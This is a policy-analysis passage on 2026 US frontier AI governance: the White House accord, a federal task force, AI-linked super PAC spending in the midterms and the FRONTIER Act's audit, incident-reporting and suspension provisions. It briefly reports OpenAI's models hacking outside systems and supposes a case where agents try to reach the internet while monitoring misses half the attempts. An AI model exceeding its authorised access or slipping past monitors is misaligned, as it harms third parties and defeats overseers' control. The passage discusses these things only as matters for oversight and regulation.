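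Sacks had attacked the idea on 13 September. In a post that Bolt reproduces, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down but to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. He wrote that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and that the threat of lawsuits over dangerous products already gave them good reason to be careful. He also disputed METR's independence, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

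Sacks's advice was hard to follow. Later in the same post he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". An agreement between two companies that dominate a market raises the most serious antitrust concerns, because customers have few other places to go. His argument works for a company that slows down alone, but the kind of agreement he suggested could expose both companies to a lawsuit.

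Within days of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Such statements may not be enough to prove an agreement, since executives can endorse the same idea without making a deal. But a written plan with dates and limits would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

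The Justice Department has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. That could reassure them about the government, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like these four from suing, so full protection would have to come from Congress.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said at a Georgetown University event on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request both regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let established companies stop competing with each other. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His objection to the combination adds to the regulatory capture argument that Sacks had been making for a year, because either measure would be easier to justify without the other.

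Some critics of the administration were just as doubtful about the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, complain of a lack of "real leadership" in Washington but still call the request a ruse. Opposition to the exemption is therefore poor evidence that someone shares Trump's view of the risks.

### From a private dinner to a joint text

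Trump changed his approach in the last week of September. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In his November essay, Amodei applauded this as progress towards international coordination, his third step.

Leading AI executives attended a White House dinner for Xi, but Amodei did not. He dined alone with Trump on Sunday 27 September, two days after Anthropic lost its case against the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. It was the two men's first one-on-one meeting, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei meet for White House dinner* (2026).

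Someone tried to spoil the dinner by sending the White House a briefing memo that accused Amodei of "deep Democratic ties" and listed his past criticism of Trump. The memo also mocked his prediction that AI would soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and cited the Pentagon dispute as a sign that he did not trust the president. The reports do not make clear who wrote it, so it is evidence of hostility among people with access to the White House but not of an official position. Trump still went ahead with the dinner.

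Two days later Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, and they released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an executive order he signed the same day, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign it.

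### What the companies promised

The accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also requires controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
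- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet and set common standards. Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law, so if the companies agreed there on when to release models, they would face the same legal risk as before.

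The third layer is the closest to what Amodei had requested, and in November he wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, because an auditor who visits once a year to test a company's monitoring software would satisfy the third layer, whereas an embedded evaluator would be on site while the company trained its models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how.

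On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's fourth layer could have helped in this case if the board committee had been willing to overrule management, because the internal team and the auditor would report to that committee as well as to the executives.

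Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This is an odd defence of the accord, which requires each company to let an outside evaluator assess its controls. Government specialists had also examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

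The companies and the president's circle interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same words. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The accord is consistent with both views. It states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but does not specify when or by whom.

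### What happens if a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but officials announced no way of enforcing it. Suppose an auditor finds that the monitoring system at one of the six companies misses half of the attempts by the company's agents to get onto the internet. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the company repairs the system. If the company leaves it unrepaired and releases its next model on schedule, the reported terms don't require the auditor to inform the government or the public. No agency can fine the company or delay the release for breaking the accord, and the company could presumably hire a different auditor next year.

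The main penalty would be embarrassment, and only if the failure became public. Anthropic's June framework would instead make the evaluator's review public and give an agency power to act.

Breaking the accord is not itself illegal, so a plaintiff or agency would have to prove a breach of some other law. The FTC has long taken action for deception against companies that broke published privacy promises, and it could try the same approach with a false claim about safety audits. Investors might sue a listed company that misled them about its controls. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face intrusion, under a state law against computer fraud.

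Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the risks. The accord provides none of these. It does give the public a standard for judging the signatories, and companies that had said little about outside audits have now promised them. That is some progress, but a law could have required the same audits of every frontier developer.

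### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members he named are Ferguson, Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

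Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. He has no background in the technology industry, but he has experience with disclosure and audit rules, which is useful for judging the accord. But his first public statement was about competition. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, arguing that American leadership would make it easier to deal with the dangers.

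According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the proper role of the federal government. The report is due around 1 February 2027, after the new Congress takes office. The Force will also study how companies report breaches and hacks, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

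Trump's case against new legislation would be strengthened by a finding that existing powers are enough, while a finding that the government learns of incidents too late would support the compulsory reporting Anthropic wants. The members' records suggest they will be sceptical of Anthropic's proposals. Ferguson had publicly doubted companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, and Michael had written the Pentagon's justification for designating Anthropic. Lutnick and Cairncross, who had dealt with the risks of particular models in June, were not named as members at the launch.

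The Force does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

### The FTC inquiry

The day after the accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The timing might suggest that the government was punishing companies that had just called for a slowdown, especially as Ferguson had criticised their request for an exemption two weeks earlier.

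But the inquiry had reportedly been under way for weeks, since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If so, it began before Amodei's September essay and cannot have been a response to it. The inquiry covers the industry rather than one company, and an agency responsible for consumer protection and competition has ordinary reasons to examine a powerful new industry.

An old inquiry could still be used to apply pressure. It would be suspicious if the FTC demanded records of Anthropic's lobbying that had nothing to do with consumers or competition, or pursued Anthropic over conduct it ignored at companies that oppose regulation, but no evidence of either has emerged. At the White House on 29 September, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people misusing AI, but not the FTC, so he was at least not using the inquiry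 as a public threat.

### Trump's praise in November

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company and its shareholders raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which broke the record SpaceX had set in June and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards, "I have a lot of respect for Dario," although he had called the company "radical left" and "woke" in February.

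Trump was praising a record share sale and said he was pleased that the industry would stay in the United States. Anthropic had not given up its demand for legislation to win this praise, as it had been circulating a draft bill only a month before. Trump's approval did not settle the Pentagon dispute.

In the same remarks Trump warned that AI companies would build abroad if officials refused them permits for data centres. He objected to safety rules on similar grounds. He did not offer Amodei any support for binding rules, and ten days later Amodei published his own principles for a federal law.

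## What did political spending and the 2026 midterms change?

Two rival networks of political groups spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections. One backed candidates who favour stricter AI rules, and the other backed candidates who favour light federal regulation. They spent most of their campaign money on primaries, so their spending can have had little effect on which party won Congress. Democrats won mainly because voters were unhappy with prices and with Trump. Many voters also opposed AI data centres, but they did not necessarily have an opinion on frontier safety laws.

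### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces this freedom to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. A super PAC can take money from companies as well as people and advertise for or against any candidate, but it may not give money to a candidate's campaign or coordinate its advertising with the campaign. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

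A nonprofit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can keep its donors secret. If an executive gives $1 million directly to a super PAC, public filings name the executive, but if the money passes through such a nonprofit, they name only the nonprofit. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* accepts that donor secrecy matters less for educational events, but objects when these nonprofits send money to super PACs.

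Donors to these groups are spending private money, so their campaigns are not government pressure on a developer, even when the donors want the same laws as the White House.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants one federal framework for AI instead of state rules. The administration wants the same, as Gold noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and its affiliate American Mission supports Republicans. In October 2026, a third affiliate, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres.

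Five people gave almost all the money that these super PACs have disclosed. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, and the investor Ron Conway gave $500,000. Together, the five gave $75.5 million of the roughly $75.8 million total, which excludes a $5 million transfer between two of the network's committees.

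Journalists often link the network to OpenAI, but the company is not among the listed donors and stresses its independence from the network. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. OpenAI's blueprint also includes preemption, the network's main aim, but combines it with compulsory safety tests. Brockman's donation is therefore better evidence of his own priorities than of OpenAI's full position.

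### Public First and Anthropic

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response to Leading the Future. Public First's parent organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic has disclosed two $20 million gifts to the nonprofit, in February and July 2026. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both were for education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

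Public First Action also finances super PACs. By the end of September it had supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million raised by the network's Democratic arm, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). It had supplied $7.9 million of the Republican arm's $8.4 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

If the nonprofit respected Anthropic's condition, other donors paid for this, and the public cannot identify most of them. The group had enough money from other donors, since it said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

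The education-only condition on Anthropic's gifts restricts the group less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $20 million that it can use only for education and $20 million that it can use for anything. If it already planned to spend $20 million on education, it can spend all of the unrestricted money on elections. Anthropic's gifts could therefore have increased campaign spending even if none of the money paid for campaign advertisements.

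Anthropic's employees made separate, personal donations. Amodei gave $1 million in May, and Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $2.2 million from five of his colleagues. The tracker groups these donations under the company's name.

### Meta's committees and the totals

Meta put company money into elections. It set aside $45 million for a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for another in California, but *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* described both as dormant in June. Two smaller Meta committees were active in state races in Texas and Illinois. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on the Texas primaries. State races mattered more to Meta than races for Congress because it wanted to counter state efforts to regulate AI.

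| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed company money | $100,000 from Perplexity, an AI search company | $40 million from Anthropic, not for candidate elections | $65 million set aside by Meta |
| Disclosed personal money | $75.5 million from five people | About $3.2 million from Anthropic employees, plus smaller gifts from others | None reported |
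| Total raised, by the group's own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026, before Anthropic's second gift | Not reported |
| Spent for or against federal candidates, from FEC filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million | Not reported |
| Wider total spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | $1.9 million by 22 June 2026 |

The wider totals for the first two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which took Public First's figure from the group. These totals probably include state races and general advertising about AI policy, which would explain why they exceed the FEC figures. Public First spent more than Leading the Future by the wider measure, but less on campaigning for or against federal candidates.

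### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for Jerry Nadler's House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was likely to replace Nadler. NPR (2026) reported that an early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

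Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores, while Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

This was Leading the Future's best-known success, but the AI networks spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. Lasher was also a state assemblyman and had once worked for Nadler, and about a quarter of voters chose other candidates. The margin was four points, so the attacks could have decided the race, but so could Lasher's connections or the way the rest of the vote split.

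Leading the Future also lost some support because of the campaign. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. In October, Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

### Scott Wiener in California, and the other contests

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's former House seat in San Francisco. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

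Wiener's victory is weak evidence that a candidate can survive an expensive campaign by opponents of AI regulation. Leading the Future spent almost all of its opposition money against Bores and did not campaign against Wiener on any significant scale. Wiener had also represented San Francisco in the state senate for almost a decade and had written well-known housing laws, so voters had plenty of other reasons to choose him.

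In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind the state's 2024 AI law, also won a House seat. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $600,000 against his Republican opponent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel benefited from a strong year for Democrats, which could easily have mattered more than the spending.

The same national swing helps to explain Leading the Future's most expensive defeat. Its affiliates spent about $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that she lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote.

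NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

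Political spending also did not guarantee that candidates would agree with their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. He came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The group also spent about $1.1 million supporting Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who called for "federal guardrails".

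### Donors and the White House

Some of Leading the Future's donors also support Trump. *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*, a report in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, describes Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale as top donors to Trump's movement. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 legislative framework.

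Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a White House adviser on AI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sits on the advisory council that Sacks co-chairs. People with these personal connections can easily exchange views, and they already agreed with the White House about state laws. But neither the connections nor the agreement is evidence that Sacks or any other official directed the super PACs' spending.

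The donors' interests also conflicted with the president's. Leading the Future spent $10.3 million supporting Democrats while Trump was trying to keep Congress Republican. Defending Our Values spent about $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. One AI-funded advertisement for her quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". It ran less than four months after he ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

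### Why Democrats won

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Exit polls suggest AI was not the main reason. Voters who said the economy was bad favoured Democrats, and CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". In the AP Voter Poll, more than half of voters said government corruption was crucial to their choice, slightly more than said so about the cost of living (Boston 25 News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

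Data centres did matter in some places. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them. The article, written by survey researchers, also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party and ideology. That is a correlation, and dislike of Trump may have turned some people against the data centres he promotes.

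### What the 56 per cent means

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* puts the split at 23 per cent "crucial" and 33 per cent "major", but describes the question as being about data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI data centers".

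A poll question that combines AI and data centres doesn't show which of the two concerns a voter. A homeowner who fears a higher electricity bill and a researcher who fears that a model will escape human control could both answer "crucial". The question also measures only how important voters find the subject, not what they want done about it, so a builder who hopes to work on a new data centre could give the same answer.

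Many people oppose data centres for reasons that a law requiring outside evaluators for frontier models would not address. In an August 2026 survey reported in Talking Points Memo, 65 per cent of adults opposed having a data centre built in their community. When asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

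Whatever voters meant by their answers, politicians may still respond to them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's spending. If he is right, the election reduced the deterrent effect of groups like Leading the Future.

### What voters think of safety rules

Polls with direct questions about rules are better evidence. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant AI developed more slowly. Mentioning slower development made it harder for people to agree without thinking. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried mainly about stolen bank details could have said yes.

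A CNBC survey was more relevant to the dispute over frontier models. It found that 52 per cent of registered voters thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32 per cent preferred development to continue, according to UA.News. The result may understate support for milder rules, because a voter who wants compulsory safety tests could still reject a pause as too drastic. Neither poll covered whether the government should be able to block a model's release, or whether federal law should override state law.

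## What would the bills before Congress require?

The main bill in the House would make developers of the largest AI models publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that threatened an imminent catastrophe. The text has changed twice since June 2026, mostly over how much state law it should override. Congress had passed neither this bill nor any rival by early December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time this Congress ends in January.

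### The draft of June 2026

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan eventually agreed in return for substantial duties on developers. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

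The 269-page draft dealt with AI education, layoffs and research funding as well as safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the safety provisions. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years.

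In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Both this preemption and CAISI's authority would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Bullock expected judges to read the preemption clause broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about what a chatbot may tell a child could count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining the model. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data, which xAI had already challenged in court.

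The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First and leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports. The co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. By contrast, the industry group NetChoice objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

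Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He accepted that federal audits could work better than state ones. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors, so he expected auditors there to compete for business by being lenient. CAISI could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licences of auditors that fell short. He objected that Congress would also cancel laws on unrelated subjects and block state laws not yet written.

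### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

On 23 July the six sponsors introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes more duties on bigger companies:

- Any developer of such a model must publish a report on it at release and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
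- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and normally report every three months on the risks of the models it uses internally.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization.

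Suppose a company earns $600 million a year from AI and has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the ten thousand chips in the earlier example about 35 days. Anthropic's June framework would cover the company because its model is above 10^25 FLOP and its revenue is above $500 million. The July bill would not cover it, whatever its revenue, because training the model took less than a third of the computation needed to make the company a frontier developer.

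But the July bill is broader than Anthropic's framework in some cases. A start-up might have $100 million in revenue, spend $600 million a year on AI and train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would fall below both financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework and have no obligations under it. Under the July bill, it would have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents, and after two years of such spending it would count as a large developer.

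A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. That restriction protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but it suits AI poorly because better methods keep lowering the computation needed for a given ability. If that computation halved every year, a model equal to one that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take a quarter as many in 2028, and its developer would have no duties unless Congress amended the law.

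The definition may also cover some companies unintentionally, because it adds the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning. If the insurance start-up described earlier fine-tuned an open-weight model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would, on one reading, have trained a frontier model. It would fall in the lowest tier but would still have to write a risk report on a model it did not build.

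### Audits and incident reports

The July bill has two kinds of outside review. A compliance auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. A licensed evaluator judges whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. If a company promised in its framework to test every two years whether its models could help with pathogens, and did so, it would pass the audit, but the evaluator could still conclude that this was far too seldom.

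Evaluators would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. They would measure the company against a standard the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model that would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so evaluators would have a lot of discretion.

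A company that received a bad report would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response. The evaluator would then give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the report. But the penalties are for failing to hire an evaluator, give it access or answer it, and for misleading the government. The bill itself does not require a company to fix what the evaluator found, though the Under Secretary's regulations might. Bullock had pointed out this weakness in the June draft.

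Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The June draft gave them 15 days. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Members of the public could also report incidents in confidence, which would have given Amazon's researchers a formal place to send their warning about Fable 5. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but could ignore those from anyone else.

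The June draft would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law. Bullock considered that protection nearly useless because it did not cover employees who reported dangerous but legal conduct. The July bill has no whistleblower protection.

### Emergency orders

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, a power the June draft did not include. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed an order would owe up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

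On 12 June 2026 Lutnick used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, with no hearing and no stated conditions for lifting them. Under the July bill he would have had to:

- give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first, or explain in writing why there was no time;
- describe the danger, and state what Anthropic had to do to have the order lifted;
- send the order to Congress within three days;
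- hold a hearing if Anthropic asked for one within ten days, decide within 30 days of the request, and carry the burden of proof.

He would also have needed evidence of a much greater danger, because the bill sets the same minimums for casualties and property damage as SB 53. Anthropic could have argued at the hearing that weaker models already on sale gave the same results.

The bill would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. The export controls lasted less than three weeks, and a provisional order under the bill could have lasted more than twice as long. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anthropic's October draft would instead require the department to persuade a judge before suspending anything.

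The sponsors also tried to stop officials from using other powers to restrict models. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an action that broke this rule. However, the rule would cover only restrictions imposed for that reason. Lutnick's June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could give the same reason and use export law again. The rule would also not cover the Pentagon's supply chain designation, which the Pentagon justified by the risk of depending on Claude, not the risk of a catastrophe.

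### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9(b) of the July bill drops the three-year limit and sets no other end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The states would therefore lose much less power than under the June draft, but the restriction would last until Congress changed the law. At a conference on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still attacking a three-year provision, which Keith places in the "Frontier AI Act" but which belongs to the June draft.

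States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and civil rights. They could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children from AI systems and set rules for their own purchases. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three preempted areas, so California's and Illinois's rules on it should survive.

Under the July text, Illinois would very probably lose the yearly audits required by SB 315, which fall within one of the three areas the clause covers. Illinois could argue that its law is not "new", because the state enacted it before Congress acted. But the clause also forbids states to enforce obligations in those areas, and the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 315 among the laws the clause is aimed at.

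Federal audits would replace them, though not at once. Section 9(b) has no delayed start, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement from that day, but the federal requirement would not apply until 1 March 2028. The federal channel for incident reports could take 180 days to open. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's plan, and Congress could close this one the same way, by delaying preemption.

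On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into floor preemption. She has not published the full text, and the outline does not specify who decides whether a state law is more protective, as Broadband Breakfast notes. Accounts also differ on which state laws would survive, which matters for Illinois. Broadband Breakfast reports that laws more protective than the bill would survive, while according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the bill would override only less stringent laws.

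Illinois's yearly audit is about equal to the federal bill's yearly compliance audit. It survives if the bill overrides only weaker state laws, but if the bill spares only stronger ones, Illinois would have to show that it demands more, for example by auditing companies that the federal bill leaves out. A court might also compare the yearly audit with the evaluator's reports every six months and find the state law weaker for the largest companies. The audits would probably survive the November version, but that depends on the wording.

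If the 72-hour federal deadline stays, the same test gives clearer results for incident reports. The federal deadline would override California's weaker 15-day deadline. New York's deadline is also 72 hours, so, as with Illinois's audit, the question is whether a state rule as strict as the federal one would remain in force.

Trahan's revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to the Politico report. The July bill already covers some of this indirectly, because it requires developers to assess the risks of models they use internally. With a specific duty, the government would presumably learn how much of a model's development its predecessor had done, even if nobody considered the work dangerous. Unlike Amodei's November principles, the outline as reported has no waiting period.

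| | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Main duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with added duties for larger companies | No change reported |
| Outside review | Licensed auditor, twice a year | Yearly compliance audit; licensed evaluator for the very largest, at least twice a year | Adds audits on recursive self-improvement |
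| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Expanded |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | No change reported |
| State law | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides rules in three areas, with no time limit | Leaves more protective state laws in force |

### The alternatives

Several other proposals compete for the same votes. Three House members, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline in November. Beyer also co-chairs the new House caucus on AI safety. A Republican co-author could matter a great deal if Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte, though an outline is a much weaker commitment than a bill.

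The Senate Commerce Committee planned during the summer to take up frontier AI legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, has since drafted a bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, has a framework that would require developers to promptly report a loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Cruz and Cantwell therefore both want Congress to act on the risks of frontier models, and a Democrat will take over as chair in January.

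The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has stricter testing rules than the July House bill. Under it, the Energy Department would run a compulsory evaluation programme for the most advanced models, and a developer that refused to take part could not release its model. Under the House bill, developers and their evaluators would do the testing, and the government would intervene only in an emergency. Bullock names the Hawley and Blumenthal bill as one of the few federal proposals that did more than set up voluntary processes.

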